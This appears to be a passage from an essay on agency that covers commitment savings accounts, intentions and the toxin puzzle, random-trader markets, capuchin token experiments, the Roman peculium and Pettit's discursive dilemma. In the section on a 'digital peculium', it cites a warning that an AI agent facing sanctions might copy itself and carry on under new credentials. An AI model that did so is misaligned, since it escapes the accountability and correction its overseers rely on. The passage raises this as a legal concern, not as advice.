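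Before making the offer, the researchers tested everyone for present bias. They asked each person to choose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum, such as 300 pesos, in a month. About 15 minutes later, they asked about the same sums in six and seven months. Someone who takes the 200 pesos now but would wait the extra month when both sums are far off has reversed her preference, just as Clara does. About 27% of people did this. Another 20% were patient about the present but impatient about the future, which Ashraf and colleagues attributed mostly to noise. If people make mistakes equally often in both directions, many of the apparent cases of present bias were noise too.

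Even so, women who showed present bias were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open an account. The difference among men was only 5 points and could easily have been chance. The opposite reversal did not predict who opened an account, and neither did answers to similar questions about rice and ice cream. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that present bias mattered more for women because women usually manage the household's money in the Philippines, so they have more reason to notice their lapses and act on them.

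After twelve months, people picked for the offer had saved on average 411 pesos more than those who got no visit, an increase of about 80% on what they had held at the start. This was a little more than a typical household's daily income. If the offer had made no difference, a gap this large would still have arisen by chance almost one time in ten. The average gain over people who got only the marketing visit was smaller and even less certain. Counting people instead of pesos gives the clearest evidence that the account itself helped, because it stops a few large savers from dominating the result. People picked for the offer were 6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings by over a fifth than those who got the marketing visit, and 10 points more likely than those who got no visit.

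In *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006), the same researchers report that after 32 months the increase in savings had shrunk to 33% and was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that people may have needed the bank to prompt them to set a new goal, slipped back into old habits, or moved on to other ways of locking up money. Another possibility is that the marketers had talked them into saving more than they wanted to. Against this, people who received the offer were more likely to say a year later that they regretted spending money. But most of them had never opened an account, so this is weak evidence of how the account holders felt.

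The savers may also have been protecting their money from other people. One woman complained that her husband "would not let her save". Among married women who had started with less say than most over household decisions, those picked for the offer later reported having more say, and their households bought more goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. But married women were no more likely than single women to open an account, and protecting money from a husband does not explain why present bias predicted which women opened one. The follow-up paper concludes that the account served both purposes, which makes it harder to treat every locked account as a case of someone planning against her own later wishes.

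### Penalties that were too small

The locked account stopped people from withdrawing money but did not make them deposit more. About half the accounts still held only the opening deposit after a year. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) tested an account at another bank in Mindanao whose customers promised to make regular deposits, usually weekly, for three to six months. If they fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account and gave part of their money to charity. Customers chose the size of this penalty, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos.

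Of the 423 people who received the offer, 114 accepted. The offer raised savings by an average of 429 pesos, while people who got neither this account nor a locked one saved only 27. Yet 63 of those who accepted (55%) broke their commitment and paid the penalty, which for most was about a day's wage. The average was still high because the other 51 completed their plans in full.

Bad luck does not explain most of the failures. Of the 63 customers, 35 never made a deposit after opening the account. If emergencies had been the main cause, customers would have dropped out steadily over the months, because people in the study later reported in a survey that emergencies such as illness or a lost job happened at a rate of about 3% a week.

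John's explanation is that many people know they have a problem but underestimate it. Clara halves later payoffs, but suppose she thinks she multiplies them by 0.55. She then expects the form to be worth −6 + 5.5 = −0.5 to her tomorrow, so she decides that a penalty of 0.6 will be enough, and she doesn't make it larger because she might fall ill and have to pay it anyway. The next day, doing the form is worth −1 to her and paying the penalty −0.6, so she skips the form and pays. She would have been better off making no commitment. Consistent with this, 80% of John's customers chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed.

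To measure how well people knew themselves, John asked them to imagine winning ten free restaurant evenings to use over two years, and to say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. Among people with present bias, those who expected more temptation were less likely to open the account, but chose larger penalties if they did. This fits John's explanation, since someone who knows that only a large penalty would work may decide that it is too risky. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* notes that economists have treated demand for commitment as evidence that people foresee their own reversals. John's result complicates that inference, because the people who foresaw their reversals best were less likely to commit.

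Simple survey questions may not be a good guide to who will choose a commitment. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), an experiment with pawnshop customers, found that present bias measured by hypothetical choices did not predict who chose structured payments for their loans. John likewise found that present bias alone did not predict who opened an account, though it helped predict who would open one and then default.

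### Bratman on intentions

In these economic models, plans don't in themselves affect later choices. When tomorrow comes, Clara works out again what she prefers, even though she had already decided to do the form. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that this leaves out intentions, which people form all the time and which work differently from desires.

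An intention settles the question of what to do. A woman may want both to spend Christmas with her sister in Manila and to host a party at home, but she can't sensibly intend to do both. Once she decides on Manila, other people can rely on her being there.

She then has to work out how to carry out the decision. She has to book a ferry, find the fare and ask a neighbour to feed the chickens. She can leave most of these details open in October, as long as she settles them in time. The intention also narrows her options, because she no longer has to consider invitations that would keep her at home.

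Finally, an intention resists reconsideration. She doesn't ask herself every morning whether Manila is still the best choice. That would take time, and neither she nor her sister could make further plans that depend on the answer. She should think again if the ferry company goes bankrupt, but not merely because a party has started to sound more fun. *Agency and time* (Ferrero, 2022) describes how computer scientists borrowed these ideas for IRMA, a design for AI programs with limited time to think. Researchers can vary how readily such a program gives up its plans, and so compare stubborn planners with opportunistic ones.

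If Bratman is right, some people can keep to a plan without a lock. They can refuse to reconsider the plan, as the philosopher Richard Holton recommends for resolutions against temptation. Or they can reconsider it but discount what they want at that moment, because they know the craving will pass and does not reflect what they want in the long run.

In John's study, marketers encouraged everyone, including people who were not offered a commitment account, to write down a purpose, a sum, a date and a schedule of deposits. Of the 582 people who had only an ordinary account, just one reached the planned sum in it. But about 41% of the people who were not offered a commitment account later said they had paid for the thing they were saving towards, and few had borrowed to do it. They may have kept their money somewhere else or had an unexpectedly good month. Many seem to have kept the goal but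 dropped the schedule, which is normal on Bratman's view, since people often change the means and keep the end.

### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, tests how much force an intention can have. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. He will use a reliable brain scanner to check whether you do. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, and you may change your mind as soon as you have been paid.

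Almost anybody would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You will have no reason to drink it, and you know that now. If you are sure that you won't drink it, you can't intend to. Kavka concluded that we need a reason to do something before we can intend to do it, and that a reward for having the intention isn't enough.

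Kavka's toxin puzzle fits the definition of time inconsistency, because the best plan tonight is one that you will prefer to abandon tomorrow without having learned anything new. It doesn't require present bias, since someone who discounted the future at a constant rate, or not at all, would have the same problem. Governments have it too when they borrow money that they will later prefer not to repay. You could solve the problem with a commitment, such as a contract to give away two million dollars if you didn't drink the toxin, but Kavka's billionaire forbids this, along with tricks such as hiring a hypnotist.

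Bratman's difficulty is that intentions are supposed to resist reconsideration. If they resist it strongly enough, you should be able to decide tonight, refuse to think about it tomorrow, and drink. But refusing to think about it would be foolish when you know that a moment's thought would spare you a day of pain. To separate this case from ordinary temptation, Bratman later proposed asking how you would feel about having followed the plan once it was over. A woman who leaves her savings alone until December will probably be glad she did, while someone who drinks the toxin will wish he hadn't, since he would have had the money anyway. So Bratman thinks it is reasonable to stick to the savings plan but not to the plan to drink, and he accepts that a rational person who foresees this can't win the million.

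David Gauthier thought this conclusion was too pessimistic. He compared whole courses of action. Intending to drink and then drinking leaves you ill for a day but a million dollars richer, which is better than never forming the intention. A person who carries out such plans does better than one who doesn't, so on Gauthier's view it is rational to drink. The weakness of his argument is that by the afternoon it would be better still to keep the money and pour the toxin away, and Gauthier has to say that a rational person would ignore this option. He may have shown that it is advantageous to be the sort of person who drinks, but that doesn't show that drinking makes sense when the time comes.

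Bratman's answer seems better to me as an account of people, but it limits what planning can do.

An intention doesn't remove or penalize any later option, so it isn't a commitment in the way a locked account is. It works when the planner will still have some reason to carry it out, and the person in the toxin puzzle has no reason to drink the toxin.

### One saver or many

Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, separates two things that planning seems to need. The first is to last through time. A pigeon lasts through a morning of pecking at seeds, but on Ferrero's account it cares only about the seed in front of it. The second is to care about distant times and plan for them. Ferrero imagines agents that exist only for a moment but can still do this. Such an agent could start something and hope that later agents would continue it, but could never steer it.

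People have both abilities, but they too can act only in the present. Ferrero uses the term "temporal self" for a person as they think and act at a particular time. Clara's Monday self can decide what should happen on Friday, but only her Friday self can do it, and by then she may no longer care about her reasons from Monday. The locked account solved this problem for withdrawals, because once a customer had signed, the bank would hold the money whatever she later wanted. Deposits still depended on what she did each week, and most of the plans failed at that step.

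Many economists model these separate selves as players in a game. Each day's Clara has her own preferences and chooses her best move given what she expects later Claras to do. To predict the outcome, the economist starts with the last player and works backwards. Tomorrow's Clara will skip the form, so today's Clara either gives up on it or sets a penalty for skipping it.

The game can also explain how people control themselves without a penalty. The psychiatrist George Ainslie suggested that they treat today's choice as a precedent. Suppose Clara faces a new form every day and believes that she will do all the later ones if she does today's, and none of them if she skips it. Today's form is still worth −1 to her. But each later form is worth ½ × (10 − 6) = +2 to her today, so even one is enough to make today's worth doing. This fails if she knows which form will be the last. She then knows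 that she will skip it, because no later form depends on it. That means nothing depends on the form before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier form, including today's.

On the other reading, Clara is one agent with a weak will. Both readings can use the same formula and predict the same behaviour, so it is hard to decide between them by looking at what savers do. For example, 110 of the Green Bank's accounts reached their chosen date within the first year, and customers left the money in 109 of them. Their later selves may have agreed with the plan, but many of the accounts held only about $2, which was hardly worth a trip to the bank.

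The readings differ more over whether a commitment benefits the saver. A penalty makes today's Clara better off by 2 and tomorrow's Clara worse off by 1. If they are separate agents, today's Clara is forcing tomorrow's Clara to work for her and needs some justification. If they are the same agent, Clara is just putting up with a dull afternoon to get a refund. John assumes the second view when she judges her savers' welfare by adding up what they get in each period, without giving extra weight to the present.

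Ferrero thinks a person's selves at different times can cooperate as neighbours might, each for its own reasons, or share a single point of view from which the whole plan belongs to one person. Existing over time doesn't guarantee the shared view, because a person can change her mind about everything. She has to keep taking up that view. Ferrero considers devices such as locked accounts a last resort, because someone who relies on them manipulates her future selves instead of planning with them.

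The single-agent reading has an advantage for deciding what counts as an agent. Clara's ranking of particular dated events changes overnight, so an economist who requires a fixed ranking, as Ross describes, would have to count a new agent each morning. But her rankings all come from the same rule, which is to halve the value of anything that is not happening now. That rule, together with what she knows, explains why she makes the plan, drops it and might pay someone to hold her to it. Splitting her into daily selves can help us work out what she will do, but it explains nothing that the rule does not already explain.

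A bargain between selves also has no outside enforcer. Monday's Clara can't object on Friday, so only Friday's Clara can enforce the deal, and she can let herself off. The Green Bank's customers avoided this problem by making their agreement with the bank.

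## Markets run by random traders

When many people trade for things they prefer, goods tend to end up with those who value them most. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder reported that a market can achieve almost the same result when its traders are computer programs that name prices at random. This finding bears on agency because trading looks like evidence of an agent, even if it seems to demand less of one than making arrangements months ahead, as the savers in Mindanao did. Someone who swaps a coat for a lamp presumably prefers the lamp.

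Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that the work on random traders grew out of the stock market crash of 1987, which the press blamed on computerised trading. He doubted this and started a course on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University. His students traded against each other by hand, then wrote programs to trade for them, and then asked him to enter a program too. He and Gode wrote one with a single line of code. It made each seller ask for a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer offer a random price between zero and what the good was worth to it. The program had no memory, learned nothing and did not try to maximise profit.

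Six copies of the program acted as buyers and six as sellers. They achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, almost the same share as the students trading by hand. Gode and Sunder assumed they had made a programming error and spent months looking for it. They found many errors, but correcting them did not change the result.

### How the auction works

The traders used a double auction, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out asks whenever they like. Only the highest bid and the lowest ask count. As soon as a bid meets or exceeds an ask, those two traders make a deal at whichever of the two prices came first. In Gode and Sunder's version, a deal cancelled all the other offers, and the bidding started again.

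*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation* (Tubaro, 2009) gives an example with five units on each side of the market. Suppose each unit belongs to a different trader, who knows only their own value or cost.

| Buyer | Value to the buyer | Seller | Cost to the seller | Gain if these two trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Z | 1 | 9 |
| B | 8 | Y | 3 | 5 |
| C | 6 | X | 5 | 1 |
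| D | 4 | W | 7 | −3 |
| E | 2 | V | 9 | −7 |

If A pays Z a price of 6, A gains 4 and Z gains 5. A different price would divide the gain differently, but the total would still be 9. The largest possible gain for the whole market is 9 + 5 + 1 = 15, which occurs when A, B and C buy from X, Y and Z and nobody else trades. Economic theory predicts this outcome at a single price between 5 and 6, because only those three buyers would pay that much and only those three sellers would accept it. The efficiency of a market is the gain it produces divided by the largest possible gain.

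If all ten people trade, the total gain is only 5, for an efficiency of 33%. Who trades with whom doesn't matter, since the five values always add up to 30 and the five costs to 25. An efficient market therefore has to keep D, E, V and W from trading.

### Why the limit matters

Gode and Sunder also tested random traders that were free to make losses. These buyers could bid more than the good was worth to them, and the sellers could ask for less than it cost. Given enough time, every unit would change hands, because some bid would eventually exceed some ask. In Tubaro's example, efficiency would then be 33%. Tubaro reports that efficiency in the experiment was low when traders could make losses and close to 100% when they could not. The two kinds of program differed only in this limit, so it must explain the improvement.

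The limit rules out many of the bad deals. V cannot ask for less than 9, so only A can buy from V. It also affects who trades first. A's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 10, while E's are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so if each makes one bid, A's will be higher nine times out of ten. Since only the highest bid counts, A will probably buy before E. Z will usually undercut V for the same reason. Once A and B have bought from Z and Y, the only possible deal is between C and X, at a price between 5 and 6. Random prices can therefore end up near the predicted one.

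The limit alone does not ensure high efficiency. A could still buy from V, B from W, C from X, D from Y and E from Z, with a gain of 1 per trade and an efficiency of 33% again. The auction makes this unlikely by giving priority to the best offers.

A simpler market shows how much priority can achieve. A seller has one unit, which costs nothing to supply. One buyer values it at 1, and an enormous crowd of other buyers value it at some lower amount β. If the seller picks a buyer at random, someone in the crowd will almost certainly get it, and the gain could be close to zero. Suppose instead that everyone makes one random bid within their limit, and the highest bid wins. The best bid from such a large crowd will be almost exactly β, so the first buyer wins with probability 1 − β. The expected gain is

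(1 − β) × 1 + β × β = 1 − β + β²

This is lowest when β = ½, where it equals ¾. If the crowd values the good much less than the first buyer does, it rarely wins, and if it values the good almost as much, little value is lost when it wins. Sunder gives the same 75% as the worst case for this rule. If sellers can name prices too, the worst case is 81% when traders can keep bidding and 50% when they get only one round.

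### Is the limit part of the market?

Gode and Sunder described the limit as a budget that the market imposes on its traders. On this view, the order came almost entirely from the market. Gjerstad and Shachat disagree in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. A market may stop buyer A from spending money she doesn't have, but she might arrive with 50, and nobody else knows that the good is worth only 10 to her. To enforce the limit, the organisers would have to find out what the good is worth to her and how much money she has, then take 40 from her. In an ordinary market, A refuses to pay 11 because she doesn't want to lose money. Tubaro likewise argues that traders who avoid losses have more than zero intelligence.

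The programs were less like ordinary buyers than like a broker whose client has told him to pay no more than 10. Gode and Sunder chose each program's limit and wrote the rule that the program must not exceed it. The limit explains why a program never offers certain prices, but not why a buyer bids 9 and then bids 2 in exactly the same situation. If the programs have any agency, they have no more than a thermostat does.

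Human traders also keep prices steadier within a trading period than random traders do. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation, a measure of how far prices typically are from their average, was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. Prices set by random traders may settle towards the end of a period, but they jump around again at the start of the next. Programs that estimated their chances of trading from the record of earlier offers did about as well as people, with a median of 1.74. So the auction can get goods to the right buyers without any learning, but steady prices seem to require some.

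Cliff and Bruten found in *Zero is Not Enough* that even the average price can differ significantly from the predicted one when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose the five buyers in the table face dozens of sellers, each with a cost of 5. Sellers who wanted customers would undercut each other until the price was about 5. Random sellers never ask for less than 5 and nearly always ask for more, so the average price stays too high. The goods still end up with A, B and C rather than D and E, so the market is fully efficient even though the average price is wrong.

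### Shoppers who choose at random

Gode and Sunder built on a 1962 article by the economist Gary Becker. Economists usually explained the law of demand, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, by assuming that shoppers choose what they like best. Becker showed that the law also holds for shoppers who choose at random.

*Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) explains the argument with onions. If onions become more expensive, a fixed grocery budget buys fewer of them, so even someone who fills her basket at random will on average take home fewer. Peck (2006) gives the algebra. If a shopper with income *I* spends a random share of it on a good with price *p*, and every share is equally likely, then

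average amount bought = ½ × *I*/*p*

Suppose a crowd of shoppers have £12 each and choose at random how many bags of onions to buy, with every amount they can afford equally likely. They will buy an average of six bags each at £1 a bag and three at £2, so demand falls as the price rises even though none of them has a preference about onions.

Becker made the same argument about shoppers who buy whatever they bought last time. As Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer explain in *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (2013), when the price of a good rises, those who buy a lot of it can no longer afford their usual basket and have to cut back, even if everyone else keeps buying the same things.

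Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) cautions that this is true of the slope of the demand curve but may not be true of efficiency. Becker's random shoppers have no equivalent of the rule against losses in Gode and Sunder's auction, so a shopper who hates onions may still buy them. The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had explained how shoppers respond to prices but not where the prices come from. Gode and Sunder's auction partly answers him, since its prices come from the traders' own offers.

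Becker meant to defend the standard theory by showing that its predictions would hold even if people were irrational. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* argues instead that if the predictions hold however people choose, their success gives us no reason to believe the theory's account of choice. That seems right to me, and it is a problem for revealed preference, because an economist who saw only the crowd's purchases could infer a preference ranking that no shopper has.

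### Monkeys with money

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that nobody had ever seen a dog make a "fair and deliberate exchange" of bones with another dog. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases*, used this remark to introduce a study of capuchin monkeys that had learned to buy food and, unlike Gode and Sunder's programs, had appetites of their own.

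A monkey entered a small chamber and received a tray of 12 aluminium tokens. Experimenters stood on opposite sides of the chamber, each holding a dish of food in one hand and holding out the other hand for a token. The monkey put a token in one person's hand and got the food from that person's dish. The experimenters then swapped sides, so a monkey that preferred one of them had to follow that person across the chamber.

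In the first test, three monkeys could spend tokens on apple or another food they liked (gelatin for two of them, grapes for the third). Once a monkey's choices had settled, the researchers halved the price of apple by giving two pieces per token. They also cut the monkey's budget to nine or ten tokens, so it could afford roughly what it had been buying before and not much more.

Suppose a monkey had been buying six pieces of apple and six of gelatin. At the new prices, it can still buy exactly that with nine tokens. It could also buy two pieces of apple and eight of gelatin, but choosing that now would be inconsistent, because it would have cost only ten tokens at the old prices and the monkey chose something else. A consistent monkey will therefore buy at least as much apple as before, and all three did.

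| Monkey | Share of tokens spent on apple, before and after | Pieces of apple per session, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FL | 47%, 69% | 5.6, 13.8 |
| NN | 42%, 64% | 5.0, 12.8 |
| AG | 51%, 50% | 6.1, 9.0 |

Chen and colleagues, citing Becker, point out that a monkey choosing at random could also pass this test. It would spend half its tokens on apple, buying six pieces with the original budget and nine with AG's reduced one, which almost exactly matches AG's results. AG may have wanted to divide its spending equally, or it may have ignored the prices. The other two monkeys' results are more convincing because they spent a significantly larger share of their tokens on apple after it became cheaper. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer mention a similar complaint by Bruce Caldwell, who thought several tests of economic rationality, including one on rats, were too ambiguous to confirm it.

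Later tests with five monkeys are harder to explain by chance. In one test, two experimenters offered the same gamble, an equal chance of one or two pieces of apple. The first showed one piece and sometimes added another, while the second showed two and sometimes took one away. The monkeys chose the first in 71% of trials. In another test, both experimenters always gave one piece, but one of them showed two first. The monkeys chose the other experimenter 79% of the time. A monkey that cared only about how much it ate would have had no reason to prefer either experimenter. Chen and colleagues interpret the results as loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, which is also common in people.

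These experiments don't refute Smith, because the monkeys traded with people who had trained them, set the prices and ignored any tokens the monkeys threw out of the chamber. No monkey bargained with another. But the experiments do show that some monkeys had preferences and acted on them, as agency requires.

Individual monkeys showed their preferences in what they did when their options changed. A market's overall success is much weaker evidence of its traders' preferences, because Gode and Sunder's auction was about as efficient with random programs as with business students. An institution's rules can produce order that its traders lack, so a successful trade may be better evidence about the rules than about the trader. This applies equally to AI systems that buy and sell.

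## Enslaved managers in Roman business

Many enslaved people in ancient Rome traded for a living. Unlike Gode and Sunder's programs, which traded successfully with hardly any agency, these people had all the abilities of an agent. They ran shops, workshops and ships, bought stock on credit and haggled with suppliers, yet the law classed them as property and gave them no legal standing. The jurist Ulpian wrote that a slave "cannot owe anything", and that nobody could owe a slave anything either. His remark survives in the Digest, a sixth-century collection of earlier legal writing that Scott (1932) translated as *The Digest or Pandects*.

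Roman law wronged enslaved managers. They remembered, planned, traded and made deals as well as anyone else. They lacked legal standing because other people held power over them, not because of any inability.

An owner who wanted an enslaved person to run a business could set aside a fund called a *peculium*. It could include money, goods, land, customers' unpaid debts, and even other enslaved people. The manager, who might be a man or a woman, handled the fund from day to day, but it still belonged to the owner, who could take it back at any time.

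Under the older civil law, owners were not liable for contracts made by the people they enslaved, so selling to an enslaved manager on credit was risky. From about the second century BC (the dates are disputed), the praetors, the magistrates in charge of civil lawsuits, began to let creditors sue the owner. *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses* (Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, 2020) argues that this made outsiders more willing to deal with enslaved managers, and owners more willing to use them.

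### What a creditor could recover

The jurist Gaius described the creditor's options in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, a textbook from the second century AD. How much the owner had to pay depended mainly on how much he had involved himself in the business.

Suppose an enslaved man called Stichus borrows 10,000 sesterces from Titius to buy olive oil, and most of the oil goes rancid. Stichus has 7,000 sesterces' worth of goods left. He also owes his owner 4,000 from an earlier loan.

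If the owner has only let Stichus have a peculium, Titius can bring the action on the peculium (*actio de peculio*). The judge deducts the 4,000 Stichus owes his owner from the 7,000 in the peculium, leaving 3,000. The owner pays Titius that 3,000 and keeps the other 4,000. Titius cannot claim any of the owner's other property.

The owner loses this priority if he knew that Stichus was trading with the fund and didn't object. He and Titius must then share the trading stock in proportion to what each is owed. Stichus owes 14,000 in all and has 7,000, so Titius gets 5,000 and the owner gets 2,000, half of what each is owed.

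If the owner put Stichus in charge of an oil shop, Titius can bring the action on a manager's contracts (*actio institoria*) and recover the whole 10,000. A similar action (*actio exercitoria*) applies if the owner made Stichus captain of a ship and Stichus borrowed the money for the ship. The table uses the same sums in every case.

| What the owner did | What the owner pays Titius | What the owner has left of the 7,000 |
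|---|---|---|
| Allowed Stichus a peculium | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Knew he was trading with it | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Put him in charge of a shop | 10,000 | Nothing, and 3,000 more to find |
| Made him captain of a ship | 10,000 | Nothing, and 3,000 more to find |

An owner also had to pay for any benefit he had received. If Stichus had spent 2,000 of the loan repairing the owner's house, the owner would owe Titius that 2,000, plus up to 3,000 from the peculium.

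A creditor could sue the owner for the full debt only if it arose from the business the owner had appointed the manager to do. Someone who lent a captain money for repairs had to know the ship needed them, but did not have to make sure he spent the money on them. The jurist Africanus considered the case of a lender who advanced money for a sail on an island where there were no sails to buy. Ulpian defended the right to sue a shipowner over his captain's contracts on the ground that people who deal with a captain often have no chance to find out who he is or whether he is free.

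A shop owner could avoid liability under the manager's action by putting up a notice telling people not to do business with Stichus. The notice had to be in front of the shop, legible from the ground, and in Greek or Latin depending on the place. But it did not protect him from the action on the peculium, as Scott's translation shows. He also could not escape that action by emptying the fund before a creditor sued, because the judge would count whatever he had removed in bad faith.

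In about 222, a man named Callistus had a contract with an enslaved person whose owner refused to pay more than the peculium. Zwalve's *Callistus's Case* describes how Callistus asked the emperor Alexander Severus whether he could sue the owner for the rest. On Gaius's account, he would have needed to show that the owner had ordered the deal, appointed the enslaved person as manager or profited from the contract.

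### Was it a company?

An owner who could lose only the peculium was much like a modern shareholder, who can lose only what they paid for their shares. Several people could also jointly own one enslaved manager. *Depersonalization of business in ancient Rome* (Abatino, Dari-Mattiacci and Perotti, 2011) argues that these arrangements gave Roman businesses some of the main features of a company, although Roman law had no general company form.

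The working paper *Early elements of the corporate form* (2009) lists four features of the corporate form. The business could continue when its owners changed, the manager's contracts could bind the owners, the owners' liability was limited, and the business's creditors had first claim on its assets, ahead of the owners' personal creditors (entity shielding). According to the paper, owners had previously owed nothing on the manager's contracts, so the praetors created limited liability by making owners pay more.

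A creditor of a jointly owned slave could sue one owner instead of suing each for a share. Suppose two people own Stichus equally, each holds 5,000 of his peculium, and he owes a lender 8,000. The lender can recover the whole 8,000 from either owner, and whoever pays can recover 4,000 from the other. Gaius thought it unfair that someone who had dealt with one person should have to sue several.

Historians have questioned how common such businesses were and how closely they resembled companies. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci trace the debate to a 1984 book by Andrea Di Porto. His critics replied that jointly owned slaves were often workers rather than managers, and that any owner could break up the business by suing to divide the shared property. Fleckner (2013), in *The Peculium*, found no surviving source that shows a peculium funding a large venture, and suggested that the peculium may have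 been mainly a way of making gifts to dependants. In *Roman Business Associations*, he argues that the peculium of a jointly owned slave was even less stable than an ordinary Roman partnership, which many events could end.

Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2014), in *Incomplete Organizations*, object, more basically, that the peculium did not give the business's creditors first claim to its assets. If Stichus's owner went bankrupt, Titius would have no better right to the oil than the owner's other creditors, so by their definition the business was not a legal entity. It lacked full asset partitioning, the legal separation of a business's property from its owners' property. Later companies such as the Hudson's Bay Company relied on that separation.

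This objection seems to rule out calling the business a company, but it doesn't affect the argument about limited liability. The 2011 article claimed only limited entity shielding. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci accept that most of these businesses were small or medium-sized, and they attribute this to the people involved lacking information. For example, Titius might not know how much Stichus already owed his owner, and one owner might not know what another was doing with the fund.

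### Keeping a promise and answering for it

Whether or not the business was a company, its contracts raise two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the person making a promise can keep it, and who is liable if they don't.

Like Stichus, an adult son whose father was still alive generally could not own property in his own right and might run a shop with a peculium. If the son failed to pay, though, his creditor could sue both him for the whole debt and his father up to the value of the peculium, while Stichus's creditor could sue only the owner. This difference came from the two men's status, and it held even if they were equally honest, equally good at selling oil, and had made the same promise in the same words.

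Roman jurists knew that enslaved people could make and keep promises, and they accepted that a slave could incur a "natural obligation". Nobody could enforce this obligation against him in court, but someone else could guarantee the debt, and if the slave paid it, he could not get the money back.

Roman law also held enslaved people responsible for their earlier wrongs after they were freed. If an enslaved man named Stichus stole something, the victim could sue his owner, who could either pay damages or hand Stichus over. If Stichus had since been freed, the victim could sue him directly. The law thus treated him as the agent who had committed the theft, although it had treated him as a thing when he committed it.

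An enslaved manager's legal status made it harder for him to keep his word. Stichus might plan to pay Titius in March and have the money ready, but his owner could take it in February. Titius could then sue the owner, but Stichus could not, because according to Gaius there could be no obligation between an owner and a person in his power. By that rule, an enslaved person who had saved up to buy his freedom had no contractual claim against an owner who took the money and refused to free him. To be able to keep a promise, a person needs some secure control over the means of keeping it, as well as memory and good intentions.

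A manager's own abilities matter less to a creditor when somebody else will pay. Gaius remarked that many people put boys and girls in charge of shops. The owner was still liable for their contracts, and Ulpian said the owner had only himself to blame for choosing them.

Modern law has stricter rules about whose promises bind them. In England, people under 18 can get out of most contracts, though they must pay a reasonable price for necessities such as food. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, adults lack the capacity to make a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it up or communicate a choice. They need to retain the information only long enough to decide, so amnesia like K.C.'s would not automatically disqualify someone. A contract made without capacity may still be binding if the other side had no reason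 to suspect the incapacity.

These rules are meant to protect people who might not understand what they are agreeing to, and do not take away their legal personality. A baby can inherit a fortune and sue through an adult, although it cannot promise anything. Stichus could promise to deliver oil and do so, but he could not own the oil or sue a customer who refused to pay. The ability to make contracts therefore cannot be used as a test for legal personality, or the reverse.

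### A peculium for software

Some legal writers want to adapt the peculium to machines. In a 2011 article, the law professor Ugo Pagallo compared robots to enslaved people in Rome, since both are treated as things but act with some autonomy. Andrew Katz made the same comparison with software agents in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome*. In *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, Izumo presents the "digital peculium" as an alternative to making robots legal persons, which Izumo considers premature. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that AI agents could be required to have registered capital or insurance to cover any damage they cause.

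*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that legislators can already create such funds, and that the long-discarded law of slavery is a poor argument for doing so. The Roman-law scholar Cursi (2026) argues in *IA* that the status of an enslaved person is not a meaningful model for AI liability. Roman owners could rely on managers who already understood what a promise was, whereas a fund for software would pay for broken promises without making the software better at keeping them.

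It could also be difficult to hold the right AI system responsible. If Stichus stole from someone and was then freed or changed owners, the victim still knew whom to look for, because there was only one Stichus. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that an AI agent facing sanctions might copy itself and carry on under new credentials.

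## A committee whose votes contradict each other

Someone who lends money to a company or a club deals with several people who may disagree, so it is less clear than with a single borrower that they are one agent. The philosopher Philip Pettit illustrates the problem in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) with three workers who own the company that employs them. They must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device that would protect them from electrocution.

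They agree to give up the rise if the danger is serious, the device works and they can each bear the loss, but not otherwise. After discussing it, they vote.

| Worker | Is the danger serious? | Does the device work? | Is the loss bearable? | Keep the rise or give it up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | Keep it |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | Keep it |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Keep it |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep it |

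Every worker is consistent. Each rejects a different premise, so each wants to keep the rise. But every premise passes by two votes to one. If the company's judgements are whatever most of its members think, it accepts everything that it agreed would justify buying the device but still refuses to buy it, which would be a contradiction in a person's reasoning.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had found the same pattern in courts. Suppose two of three judges think that a valid contract existed, and two think that the defendant did what it forbade, but only one judge thinks both. The defendant wins if the judges vote on the verdict, but loses if they vote on each issue and apply the law to the results. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that tries to reason together.

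The votes may also be months apart. Pettit imagines a political party that votes in March on whether to raise taxes, in June on defence spending, and in September on other spending. One member would pay for more defence by cutting everything else, another would cut defence to pay for everything else, and the third would raise taxes to pay for both. Each member's budget adds up, but the party votes two to one against higher taxes, for more defence spending and for more of everything else. To avoid such contradictions, the party has to check each new decision against a record of its old ones, much as a person relies on memory.

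### Why a better voting rule does not help

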